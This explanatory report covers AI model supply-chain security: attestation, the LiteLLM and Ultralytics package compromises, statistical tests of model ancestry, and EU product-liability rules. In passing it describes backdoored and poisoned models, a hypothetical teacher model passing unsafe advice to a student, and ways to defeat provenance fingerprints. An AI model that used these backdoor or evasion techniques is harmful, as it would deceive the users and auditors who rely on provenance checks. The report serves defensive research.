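Cesarano and Monperrus discuss three proposals for closing this gap. They think the most practical is to separate training from the steps that always give the same result. Cleaning the data, converting the weights to another format and quantizing them can usually be repeated exactly. An auditor who has the full-precision weights can quantize them with the same software and settings, then compare the hash with that of the published file. This would expose an attacker who altered the quantized file, but not a model built so that honest quantization triggers its hidden behaviour, because the auditor's copy would have the same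 behaviour and the same hash. The auditor would at least know that training is the step left unchecked.

Another proposal is for an auditor to repeat the training and check whether the result is statistically similar. The auditor would first have to learn how much honest runs differ from one another, which means paying for several. Repeating only some of the stretches between saved checkpoints would save money, but the auditor might then miss the ones that were tampered with. If an attacker tampered with 10 stretches out of 1,000 and the auditor repeated 50 chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the 10 would be about 40%.

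A more serious weakness is that a backdoor can change a model less than the ordinary variation between honest reruns does, as Tanveer's comparison of a backdoored Phi-2 with two honest copies of GPT-2 suggests. A test loose enough to accept honest reruns could easily accept a backdoored model too. Statistical reruns are better at catching a maker who lied about something large, such as one who used only half the stated data.

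The remaining proposal relies on hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or change. The processor hashes the program when it loads and signs the result with a key built into the chip. An outsider can then confirm that a particular training program ran, even if an attacker controlled the rest of the machine. Erfan and colleagues describe two early versions built for AI. AICert ties the training settings, dataset hashes and resulting model together in a hardware-backed record, and Laminator does something similar for claims about a model's properties.

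In the example above, a hardware-backed record would expose the altered loading program if the protected area included that program and somebody had reviewed the approved version. The company would have to trust the chip's maker and assume the protected area has no flaws. Cesarano and Monperrus say neither hardware attestation nor statistical reruns yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. A company that fine-tunes a small model on a few machines could use hardware attestation sooner.

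| Attack | Repeating fixed steps | Statistical rerun | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the weights during conversion | Detects it | May miss a small change | Detects it if the conversion ran in protected hardware |
| Secretly changing the training program | Misses it | May miss a small change | Detects it if somebody reviewed the approved program |
| Poisoning the dataset before anyone hashes it | Misses it | Misses it, because the rerun uses the same data | Misses it |

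None of the three methods detects data that was bad from the start. Finding it requires examining the data or looking for a backdoor in the finished model, and both are difficult.

### Two audits of earlier releases

After the March 2026 attack, LiteLLM's maintainers checked whether the attackers had tampered with older releases. They hashed each published package, searched its contents for known signs of the malware, and compared them with the matching commit in the project's source code. LiteLLM reported that every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 was clean. Its published tables cover container images from 1.78.0 onwards, but PyPI packages only from 1.81.3.

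The comparison with source code is the strongest of the three checks because it does not depend on knowing what the malware looks like. A Python package consists mostly of source files, so an extra file such as litellm_init.pth would show up as being in the package but not in the commit. The comparison would miss malicious code that an attacker had also put in the repository, so the maintainers examined the repository too and reported that nobody had added any to the main branch. They did the audit themselves, but they published the commits, so an outsider with the packages can repeat it.

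The maker of a model cannot do the same with weights, because there is no readable source from which an auditor could derive them. Hugging Face also stores models in repositories with commits, but the commit contains the finished weights, so comparing the download with it shows only that the bytes are unchanged. The maker can compare the published file with a copy saved right after training, but if the attacker was already in the cluster by then, that copy is no more trustworthy than the published file.

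Attestations helped investigators trace an older attack. In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of the Ultralytics image-recognition library in two rounds. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) dates the first version to 4 December at 20:51 UTC. That version stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours, and another was available for an hour the next day. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the attestations and Sigstore's log showed both of these versions came through the project's usual build workflow on GitHub. The malicious code therefore had to be in the source repository or have entered during the build, so investigators did not have to look for a stolen upload password. They found that the attacker had tampered with a cache of files that the build reused.

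The other two versions appeared on 7 December without attestations or matching activity in the source repository. The attacker had uploaded them directly with an old access token that the project had never cancelled. PyPI suggests the token may have been left over from before the project switched to automated publishing.

In the first round, the attestations were accurate but the software was malicious, which is what Cesarano and Monperrus fear will happen with models. Anyone who had installed only versions with a valid attestation would have been protected from the second round but not the first. The attestations were more useful for tracing the attack than for preventing it. An attestation about a training run could similarly narrow a search, by showing whether a bad model came from the maker's own cluster or from somebody who had stolen the maker's upload token. Finding the cause after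 that would be harder, because investigators can't read a set of weights the way they can read a tampered cache.

### Whether LiteLLM's build signed the malicious releases

Cesarano and Monperrus cite LiteLLM as an example of an attack in which a compromised build system adds malicious code and still produces valid signatures. But LiteLLM's maintainers say initial evidence suggests the attacker bypassed the official build workflow and uploaded the two releases directly to PyPI.

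The build system did play a part, which may explain the confusion. The maintainers believe the attackers stole their upload token from it. But stealing a token from a build server and using it elsewhere is different from making the server build malicious software. The March attack resembles the second round at Ultralytics, not the first.

The March releases probably also lacked signatures of the kind Cesarano and Monperrus mean. PyPI reports that LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers only after the attack. This system lets a build workflow publish without a long-lived token and provides attestations. LiteLLM also began signing its container images after the attack, starting with a test version of 1.83.0. Boost Security identifies the project's build service as CircleCI, which is not one of the four services PyPI lists as supporting Trusted Publishers. The project therefore probably had to keep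 a long-lived token on its build server.

The evidence so far favors a direct upload as the explanation for the March 2026 incident, though LiteLLM called its evidence initial and a full forensic report could change that conclusion. Other cases still support Cesarano and Monperrus's general point, including the first round of the Ultralytics attack. LiteLLM itself provided another in October 2026, months after their paper, when its rebuilt pipeline built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0.

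Missing attestations could not have alerted users to the March releases, because LiteLLM's earlier releases apparently had none either. By October the project was signing its releases, and the malicious one would have passed a check for a valid signature.

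## Testing a model's ancestry when records are missing

When somebody discovers that a base model is compromised, every company that uses a model derived from it needs to know. The quickest way to find the derived models is to read their publishers' declarations, but many publishers declare nothing. An investigator can test those publishers' models instead, because training leaves traces of a model's origin in its weights and answers.

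### How much publishers declare

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a model card. They used the tags in which publishers name a model's parent to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 declared descendants, and some families were nearly 40 generations deep. A derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The study covers only relationships that publishers declared, so it can't show how many they left out.

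A later census, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), counted the tags on 1,922,385 models. Only 29.6% of the models had a tag naming a base model, and 7.1% had one naming a training dataset. The base-model figure is hard to interpret because a model trained from scratch has no base model. The dataset figure is clearer because every model has training data, though some publishers describe it only in the text of the model card.

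*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that publishers also left more than half of the licence fields on Hugging Face empty. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) points out that publishers write the labels themselves, so a label may be wrong. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in about 15% of declared parent-child pairs, often from restrictive to permissive. Anyone who relied on the child's label could miss a condition that the parent's maker had imposed.

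Long chains of descent are the hardest to trace, but models with two or more rounds of derivation receive only about 7% of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

### Comparing weights

The hidden units in a language model's layers have no natural order. An engineer could swap unit 5 with unit 900 in the same layer, along with their connections, and the model would give the same answers. Training starts from random weights, so unit 5 in one model would resemble unit 5 in a separately trained model only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but keeps the units in the same order.

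Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. Its null hypothesis (the assumption it tries to disprove) is that the two models started from independent random weights. The investigator needs the weights of both models, which must have the same architecture, but not their training data. The test has three steps:

1. Compare every unit in a layer of one model with every unit in the same layer of the other, and pair them off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
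2. Measure how well the pairs line up.
3. Convert the result to a p-value, the probability of an alignment at least this good if the null hypothesis is true, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

The second step uses a rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and π(i) is the position of the unit paired with unit i. In a toy layer of five units, r is 1 if every unit pairs with the unit in the same position. If units 4 and 5 exchange partners, the sum is 2 and r is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For unrelated models, r is usually close to zero. Five units could line up perfectly by chance one time in 120, but a layer of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units, so chance can't plausibly explain a good alignment there.

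The researchers tried the test on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. It detected all 69 related pairs with extremely small p-values. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

The investigator sets the test's false-positive rate by choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 5%, the test will wrongly flag about one in 20 unrelated pairs of models. Training two models on the same data does not raise that rate. The researchers trained two OLMo models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data, then applied four versions of the test at four points in training. One of the 16 p-values was below 5%, about as many as chance would produce.

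Someone can hide a model's origin from the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies a value from one weight matrix by a value from another, so anyone who shuffles one matrix has to shuffle the other in the same way. The second version matches the two models' hidden units twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It also works on models with different architectures. Its results are not exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated model pairs.

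The researchers imitated a determined adversary by retraining one layer of a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 from scratch at double the width. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, and the test detected the relationship every time. This is good evidence that the test is robust, but they did not try retraining all 32 layers at once.

### Comparing answers

An investigator who can only send questions to a hosted model cannot compare its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare its answers instead. They send the same random prompts to the suspect model, a candidate parent and a set of control models known to be unrelated to the suspect. They then count how often the next token from the candidate and from each control matches the suspect's. The test supports the candidate as the parent only if the candidate matches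 the suspect more often than every control does, by a statistically significant margin.

Suppose the candidate matches the suspect on 40% of prompts and the closest control matches on 36%. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 10 with 500 prompts, but less than once in 1,000 with 3,000 prompts.

On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the test's positive results were correct (precision), and it identified 80–90% of the derived models (recall), using 3,000 prompts. The researchers got similar accuracy with 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the known models disagreed.

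More prompts increased recall but reduced precision, because the test began to detect slight resemblances between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which included many specialised models. A medical model may look like the child of another medical model if all the controls are general-purpose.

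A positive result shows that the suspect model resembles the candidate more than it resembles the controls, but shared training data can also cause that resemblance. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's outputs differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did, even though Code Llama is derived from Llama 2. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

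### Traces of the training order

The strongest evidence from answers alone requires the order of the model's training examples, which few makers publish. Models retain recent examples slightly better than older ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, look for this pattern in a suspect model. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of earlier writing show through.

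The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the maker's training run. The maker takes a sample of its training examples and asks how probable the suspect considers each one. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so the maker subtracts the score of an unrelated reference model. It then calculates the rank correlation between these scores and the order of training:

ρ = rank correlation of log(p_suspect(x) / p_reference(x)) with t

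Here x is a training example and t is its place in the order. If the maker shuffled its data at random, there is no reason to expect an unrelated model to assign higher probability to the later examples, even if it trained on the same text. The test therefore separates shared ancestry from shared data much better than a simple comparison of answers does.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them convincing. The probability of a correlation of 0.01 arising by chance is about one in six over 10,000 examples, but about 10⁻²³ over a million.

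The researchers tested 41 models derived from the open Pythia and OLMo families. According to the paper's summary, p-values were around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases, although the detailed results contain seven above that level. In three of the seven, the test found little or no sign of the real relationship. Those three models had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Heavy fine-tuning can therefore hide a model's origin, but it may damage the model. Six unrelated models all had p-values above 0.1.

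The test works best if the hosted service reveals token probabilities, but the researchers also got low p-values by estimating them from generated text. It is much harder when the investigator has only text that somebody else generated. One version then needs several hundred thousand tokens, while another needs only a few hundred but requires the maker to repeat the last part of the model's training several times with the data in a different order.

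Makers may be reluctant to publish their training data because of copyright claims or competitors. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of the order in which the model saw its data, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider can repeat the test.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What the investigator needs | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Zhu and colleagues) | The models started from independent random weights | Both sets of weights | Detected all 69 related pairs; the investigator sets the false-positive rate |
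| Answers (Nikolić and colleagues) | The suspect is no more like the candidate than like the controls | Answers from the suspect, the candidate and suitable controls | Precision 90–95%, recall 80–90% |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The suspect is independent of the maker's training run | Ordered training data and answers from the suspect | Very low p-values for most of 41 derived models; the investigator sets the false-positive rate |

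### Testing thousands of candidate parents

An investigator with no idea where a model came from may have to compare it with every plausible parent. Suppose there are 5,000 candidates, none of them related to the suspect. At a threshold of 5%, the expected number of false positives is

5,000 × 0.05 = 250

If one of the 5,000 is the true parent, it will be somewhere in a list of about 250 names. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

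0.05 / 5,000 = 0.00001

The chance of any false positive among the 5,000 comparisons is then at most 5%. Nikolić and colleagues use a slightly less strict version, the Holm-Bonferroni method. The investigator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5,000, the next with 0.05/4,999 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With thousands of candidates, the two methods give almost the same thresholds.

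With a million candidates, the correction would lower the threshold to 5 × 10⁻⁸. A true parent with a p-value of 0.001 would then fail, though it would pass if it were the only candidate tested. A p-value of 10⁻⁸, like most of those from the training-order test, would still pass.

Some ways of calculating p-values cannot reach such low thresholds. Zhu and colleagues also tried a version of the weight test that shuffles one model 99 times and checks whether the original resembles the other model more than the shuffled copies do. Its lowest possible p-value is 0.01. Reaching 0.00001 would take 99,999 shuffles for each candidate.

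Nikolić and colleagues test only the candidate most similar to the suspect model, checking whether it is significantly more similar than all the others. This can fail when the suspect has two parents, as a merged model does. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead returns a set of possible parents, designed to contain the true ones at a chosen level of confidence.

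None of these corrections helps if the comparison is biased. For example, two unrelated medical models could resemble each other because they were trained on the same textbooks. A stricter threshold may not remove this false positive, and testing with more prompts will make it look more certain.

### Newer tests and ways to defeat them

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) sets two requirements for a fingerprint, a feature of a model that can identify its descendants. The fingerprint should survive changes to a derived model, and it should not match unrelated models, even those with the same architecture. Researchers have found ways to make existing fingerprints fail both requirements.

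On the first requirement, *AttnDiff* (2026) lists the weak points of four kinds of fingerprint:

- Fingerprints based on weights can fail if somebody changes the model's structure.
- Those based on internal activity can drift when somebody changes the architecture or trains a new model on the old one's outputs.
- Those that rely on unusual trigger inputs can fail if the host alters the inputs before the model receives them.
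- Those based on generated text can fail if another program paraphrases the answers.

The last two would be easy for the operator of a hosted service, who controls all of the model's inputs and outputs.

Failures of the second kind can lead to false accusations. *SELF* (2025) reports that REEF, a fingerprint that depends on chosen inputs, had a very high false-positive rate. With another fingerprint, HuRef, a dishonest claimant could manipulate the inputs to make someone else's model look like a copy. *SELF* avoids this by using only the weights. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which also traces lineage from weights, cites evidence that models with the same architecture tend to develop similar weight patterns. Anyone using a weight fingerprint should therefore check how often it matches unrelated models of the same design.

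Most of these criticisms come from researchers proposing a rival method, and each team chooses the conditions for testing its own. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), for example, tests its method on five base models and about 700 suspect models, and reports better results than three earlier methods. Large tests like this are useful, but a method that outperforms earlier ones may still fail against someone who has read the paper and tries to evade it. An investigator can reduce this risk by using two tests that rely on different evidence, such as one on the model's weights and one on its answers.

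### Checking a leaked model and a doubtful label

Zhu and colleagues tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, and confirmed it was derived from Meta's Llama 2-70B. The p-value was too small for the computer to represent. Two other models of the same size, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values above 0.5 when compared with Llama 2-70B, so size alone does not explain the Miqu result.

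The other case concerns Pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study how models learn. According to its documentation, it was trained on a version of the Pile with duplicate documents removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found no sign of that dataset's training order in the model (p = 0.91). They found very strong signs of the order used for the original Pile (p about 10⁻⁶⁰) and concluded that the model's label on Hugging Face was probably wrong.

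An earlier release of the same model does match its label, so somebody may have uploaded the wrong file later. The test cannot confirm that explanation, and it gives no reason to suspect an attack. But anyone who used the model to study the effect of removing duplicates may have drawn the wrong conclusion. Checking the file's hash would not have exposed the problem.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

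Ancestry can also matter when nobody has copied a compromised model's weights. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts how they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The numbers contained no mention of cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats and answered with cat puns.

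The effect occurred when teacher and student shared a base model. Cloud and colleagues found it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and other researchers found it with a small Gemma model. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small adapter instead of all the weights. If that is right, students trained in other ways may be at less risk. The explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models because the company does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works.

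Suppose somebody has trained a teacher model to give unsafe advice, and a developer uses it to generate training data for a contract-reading assistant. The data could look clean to a reviewer, its hash would match, and the bill of materials could list it correctly. The assistant might still pick up the teacher's behaviour if the two share a base model. An investigator who learns that the teacher was compromised should therefore look first at models that were trained on its output and have the same base.

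A weight test can show that the teacher and student share a base, but not that the student was trained on the teacher's data, because a sibling that never saw that data would give the same result. If the student has a different base, Zhu and colleagues' definition treats the two models as independent, even if the student learned everything from the teacher's answers. To find out whether the student was trained on the teacher's answers, the investigator needs a record of which model generated the dataset.

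### What a positive result leaves open

A positive weight or training-order test is strong evidence that two models are related by derivation, but it does not show how. Zhu and colleagues say their test cannot tell whether one model is a fine-tuned version of the other or both descend from a third. The test also does not show which model was derived from the other, so a company that copied a rival's model could run it, get a tiny p-value and accuse the rival of copying. A signed and dated record of the original training would help to settle who had the model first.

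Timing can matter just as much after a compromise. Suppose an attacker put a backdoor in a base model in March, and the maker of a contract-reading model had started from the February version. The two versions are almost identical, so the contract model would test positive against both. The test would correctly establish the model's ancestry but not show whether it inherited the backdoor. The maker could show that it used the clean version if it had recorded the hash of the file it downloaded.

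Finding the backdoor in the contract model does not identify who put it there. The base model's maker, an intruder in its training cluster or the person who fine-tuned the contract model could have done it, and the test result would be the same in each case. A positive test also does not show why a publisher left the base model's name off a page. The publisher may be hiding a breach of the base model's licence, or may just have left the field blank, as most publishers on Hugging Face do.

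## Proving control and assigning responsibility

After a compromised component causes a loss, the people affected want to know who has to answer for it. Suspicion usually falls on whoever controlled the component, but control can mean three different things:

- Possession means holding a copy of the component.
- Practical ability means being able to change, replace or withdraw it.
- Legal control means having the right to make those decisions, through ownership, a licence, a contract or a statute.

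Control as defined earlier combines practical ability with legal authority, so possession alone is not enough. The three often belong to different parties:

| Party | Holds a copy? | Can change or withdraw it? | Has the right to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company running downloaded weights | Yes | Yes, but only its own copy | Yes, within the licence |
| Customer of a hosted model | No | No, though it can stop using the model | Only as far as the contract allows |
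| Maker of an open-weight model after release | Yes | It can replace the published file but not the copies people have downloaded | Mostly, though its licence may let others keep and change their copies |
| Thief with a stolen publishing password | Perhaps | Yes, until somebody cancels the password | No |

Control can also pass from one party to another within hours. At noon UTC on 24 March 2026, LiteLLM's maintainers had the right to decide what was published under the library's name, but the attackers had the token needed to publish under that name. PyPI could block downloads, and did so about an hour later.

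The EU's highest court has faced a similar question in data protection law, where most duties fall on the "controller" of personal data. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes its rulings that a company can be a controller because it influences how others process the data, even if it never has access to the data. The court also gives more weight to what the parties do than to the roles their contracts assign. These rulings concern personal data, so they do not settle who controls a poisoned model, but they show that a court can find that a company controls something it does not possess.

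### The argument for lineage records

The case for treating lineage records as evidence of responsibility goes like this:

1. A party is responsible for a loss if it controlled the component that caused it.
2. It must have had control at the relevant time, and somebody has to show that it did.
3. Lineage records are a main way to show it.
4. Weak lineage records therefore leave responsibility unsettled, or leave it with whichever party a default rule picks.

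The time at which control matters depends on the accusation. For a supplier accused of letting an attacker in, it is when the attacker changed the component. For a customer accused of ignoring a warning, it is the period between the warning and the harm. A supplier could have had control of the component in March, when the attack happened, but none in June, when a customer's old copy injured somebody.

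The premise that responsibility follows control has the most exceptions, and the law contains several of them.

### Whether responsibility follows control

When many people help produce a result, nobody may be clearly responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this "many hands" problem in computing in 1996, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI services make it worse. A company that builds on a hosted model depends on a provider that continues to run and change the model, whereas a company that bought a software library in the 1990s at least had the finished library. The model's provider may also depend on others, and usually no single party controls the whole chain.

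Cobbe and colleagues want to hold accountable the parties that are factually responsible for each part of the chain, but they point out that contracts often do the opposite. Large providers offer standard terms that let them change or withdraw a service at any time while disclaiming responsibility for what happens when customers use it. A provider with many customers depends little on any one of them, so a small customer can rarely negotiate. The customer may then be responsible for a model that it cannot inspect, change or be sure of keeping.

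They made a related criticism of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, when it was still a proposal. Under that draft, a customer who used a general AI service for an unintended, high-risk purpose could become responsible for meeting requirements about how the model was trained. The customer could not meet those requirements, and the provider that had trained the model would have had no duty to meet them. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to cooperate and share information in many such cases.

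Engineers' views of responsibility can also leave gaps. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. One had built a translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used, and he thought the "final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service. Another compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. The interviewees generally believed that people who worked closer to the final use had more control over harm.

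The study describes some engineers' beliefs about their responsibilities rather than their actual obligations, and it focused more on harmful uses and bias than on attacks. The same thinking could still weaken defences against a compromise. If the model's maker expects its customer to test for backdoors, and the customer assumes the maker has already done so, nobody tests and no record of a test exists. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, suggests stating which party is responsible for each task, or strengthening the points where components and their makers meet. Lineage records that accompany a model could help with both.

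Control is only one of the grounds for responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Suppose a company discovers that a supplier's email plugin is copying messages to a stranger, and tells nobody. The company can't change the plugin, but it knew about the leak and could have warned others.

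Lawmakers can also avoid the search for a controller by imposing strict liability, which makes a party pay for certain harm even if it was not careless. Some people have proposed this for algorithmic systems because of the many-hands problem, according to the online law journal Jotwell in its review of the paper by Cobbe and colleagues. The EU has applied strict liability to defective products for decades, and its new rules cover software.

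### "Manufacturer's control" in EU law

The new rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive. It takes effect through national laws, which member states had to have in place by 9 December 2026, and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", and the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, also gives that date. Under that wording, neither the new directive nor the old one, which covers only products placed on the market before 9 December, would have covered a product first sold on that day. A correction published in May 2026 fixed this.

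A person who claims under the directive has to show that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product whether customers download it or use it online, and the preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and poor cybersecurity can make it defective.

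Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers safety losses, meaning death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property that its owner does not use exclusively for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes. It does not cover leaked data or purely financial losses, so a company whose assistant goes down for three days would have to rely on a contract or another law.

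Under the directive's definition of "manufacturer's control", a manufacturer has control if it adds a component to its product, supplies an update or modifies the product, or if it authorises or consents to somebody else doing so. It also has control if it can supply software updates, itself or through somebody else. The definition therefore depends on consent and practical ability, not on holding a copy.

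For example, a vendor that sells an assistant with a built-in email plugin has consented to the plugin, even if another company supplies it. According to the preamble, a vendor does not consent just by making it technically possible to add plugins, by recommending some brands or by failing to forbid others.

Control matters most when a defect appears after the sale. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from a lack of security updates that it could have supplied. If the email plugin's maker ships a hostile update six months after the sale and the update causes somebody to be hurt, the assistant's vendor may have to pay. If the product is defective, an outside attacker's role does not reduce the vendor's liability,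 and a contract cannot take away the victim's right to compensation.

### Makers of components and modified models

When a component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim from both the component's manufacturer and the product's, and can recover the full amount from either. A component can be intangible, so a base model inside a medical assistant probably qualifies, although the articles do not mention model weights. The component's manufacturer has a defence if the defect is due to the finished product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer.

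The rules on free and open-source software shift responsibility towards companies that sell finished products. The directive does not apply to such software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable for the software's defects. Courts will have to decide how this applies to open-weight models, since many have licences that restrict their use, and some come from companies that give away the weights to sell other services.

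Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Fine-tuning could be a substantial modification if it changes what a model is for and creates a new hazard. The modifier has a defence if it can prove that the damage relates to a part the modification did not affect. This may be harder to prove after ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight in a model, than after replacing a bicycle's battery. Training a separate adapter makes the defence easier to prove, because the base file stays the same and investigators can test it alone. The developer still needs a record of which base file it used.

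The directive can also make parties liable for harm from components they never controlled, such as an importer that never saw the model's weights or a distributor that only resold the packaged product. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the company that imported the product. A distributor can become liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

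These rules show that the first premise is false as a general statement about the law. But control matters again when a party that has compensated the victim seeks to recover money from the others, as it may be able to do. The directive leaves the details of these claims between suppliers to national law, which often considers how much each party contributed to the damage. It is easier to defend the narrower premise that control is often a good basis for deciding which supplier should finally bear the cost, even if the victim can collect from another.

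### Proving control without lineage records

Evidence other than lineage records can also help prove control. Contracts can show who had the right to change a component and who had to install its updates. Access logs can show which account published a file, and an engineer may remember when they downloaded the model. In a simple dispute between two companies, this evidence may be enough.

Each substitute for provenance records has a weakness. A contract shows what someone was allowed to do but doesn't prove what they did. An access log identifies an account, but someone who stole the credentials may have been using it. Witnesses forget version numbers, and the engineer who chose the model has an incentive to overstate how carefully they chose it. Ancestry tests can link a derived model to its base, but may not distinguish a clean version from a backdoored one released a month later.

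Lineage records are hardest to replace when the supply chain is long. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party can't see the rest of it. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers, but nobody further away. It has no contract with the more distant ones, can't read their logs and wouldn't know whom to call as a witness. Researchers have the same difficulty. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that there is still relatively little evidence about which organisations supply one another.

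*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment. Without good records, it is hard to find the point of failure or the party able to repair it, and each supplier can plausibly blame another. But records may not be enough to settle who is responsible. *No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes gaps between organisations from the difficulty of tracing a cause through an AI system. A complete list of suppliers addresses the gaps, but it may not show whether a dangerous answer came from the base model, the fine-tuning or the combination of the two.

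### Missing evidence in court

Under the directive, a person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. According to the preamble, the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling evidence it already has. For instance, a vendor might have to turn thousands of log entries into a list of the model versions a hospital received.

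A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The damage comes from an obvious malfunction during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If the defect is established and typically causes the kind of damage that occurred, the court must also presume that it caused the damage. In technically complex cases, if the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, it is enough to show that the disputed point is likely. According to the preamble, the claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that the difficulty is excessive. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

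A company that hides or destroys its logs therefore takes a serious risk. The position is less clear for a company that never kept any, because the duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and this doesn't include records that never existed. The preamble partly closes this gap by treating a lack of legally required logging as a breach of a safety requirement. If no law required the log, the injured person has to rely on the presumptions for obvious malfunctions or difficult cases.

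These presumptions help an injured person win against a manufacturer, but they don't determine which supplier introduced the defect. The manufacturer may have no similar help when it tries to recover what it paid from the maker of a bad component, so weak records can leave the suppliers' dispute unsettled after the victim has been paid.

### Records that harm the company that keeps them

Good records can also prove that their owner was at fault. A fine-tuner's log might show that the company read a warning about its base model on Monday and shipped the product on Tuesday. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies have an incentive not to document risks unless the law requires it. It quotes legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help an opponent in court. It also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California appeal court decision about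 a Ford Pinto that caught fire in a crash, as a case in which internal communication about risks counted against a company.

These examples show that the incentive exists but not how often companies act on it. A simple model shows when it matters. Suppose an incident causes a loss L, and good records would always reveal who was at fault. A company believes that there is a probability q that its records would show it was to blame. If nobody has records, the company pays a default share s of the loss. Ignoring the cost of storage, it expects to pay

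with records: q × L

without records: s × L

A company saves money by keeping records only if q, the chance that it must pay for a loss when it has records, is less than s, the chance that it must pay when it has none. Suppose the loss is €1 million and q is 30%. With records, the company expects to pay €300,000. If claims against companies without records usually fail, so that s is 10%, it expects to pay only €100,000 without them and is better off not keeping them. If the law instead makes a company without records pay for the whole loss, it would pay €1 million without them, so it would have a strong reason to keep them.

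Under the lenient rule, the companies most likely to be at fault are the least likely to keep records. A duty to disclose existing evidence can make this worse, because a company that expects to hand over its logs may decide not to create them. Disclosure works better when the law also requires companies to keep logs and penalises those that don't.

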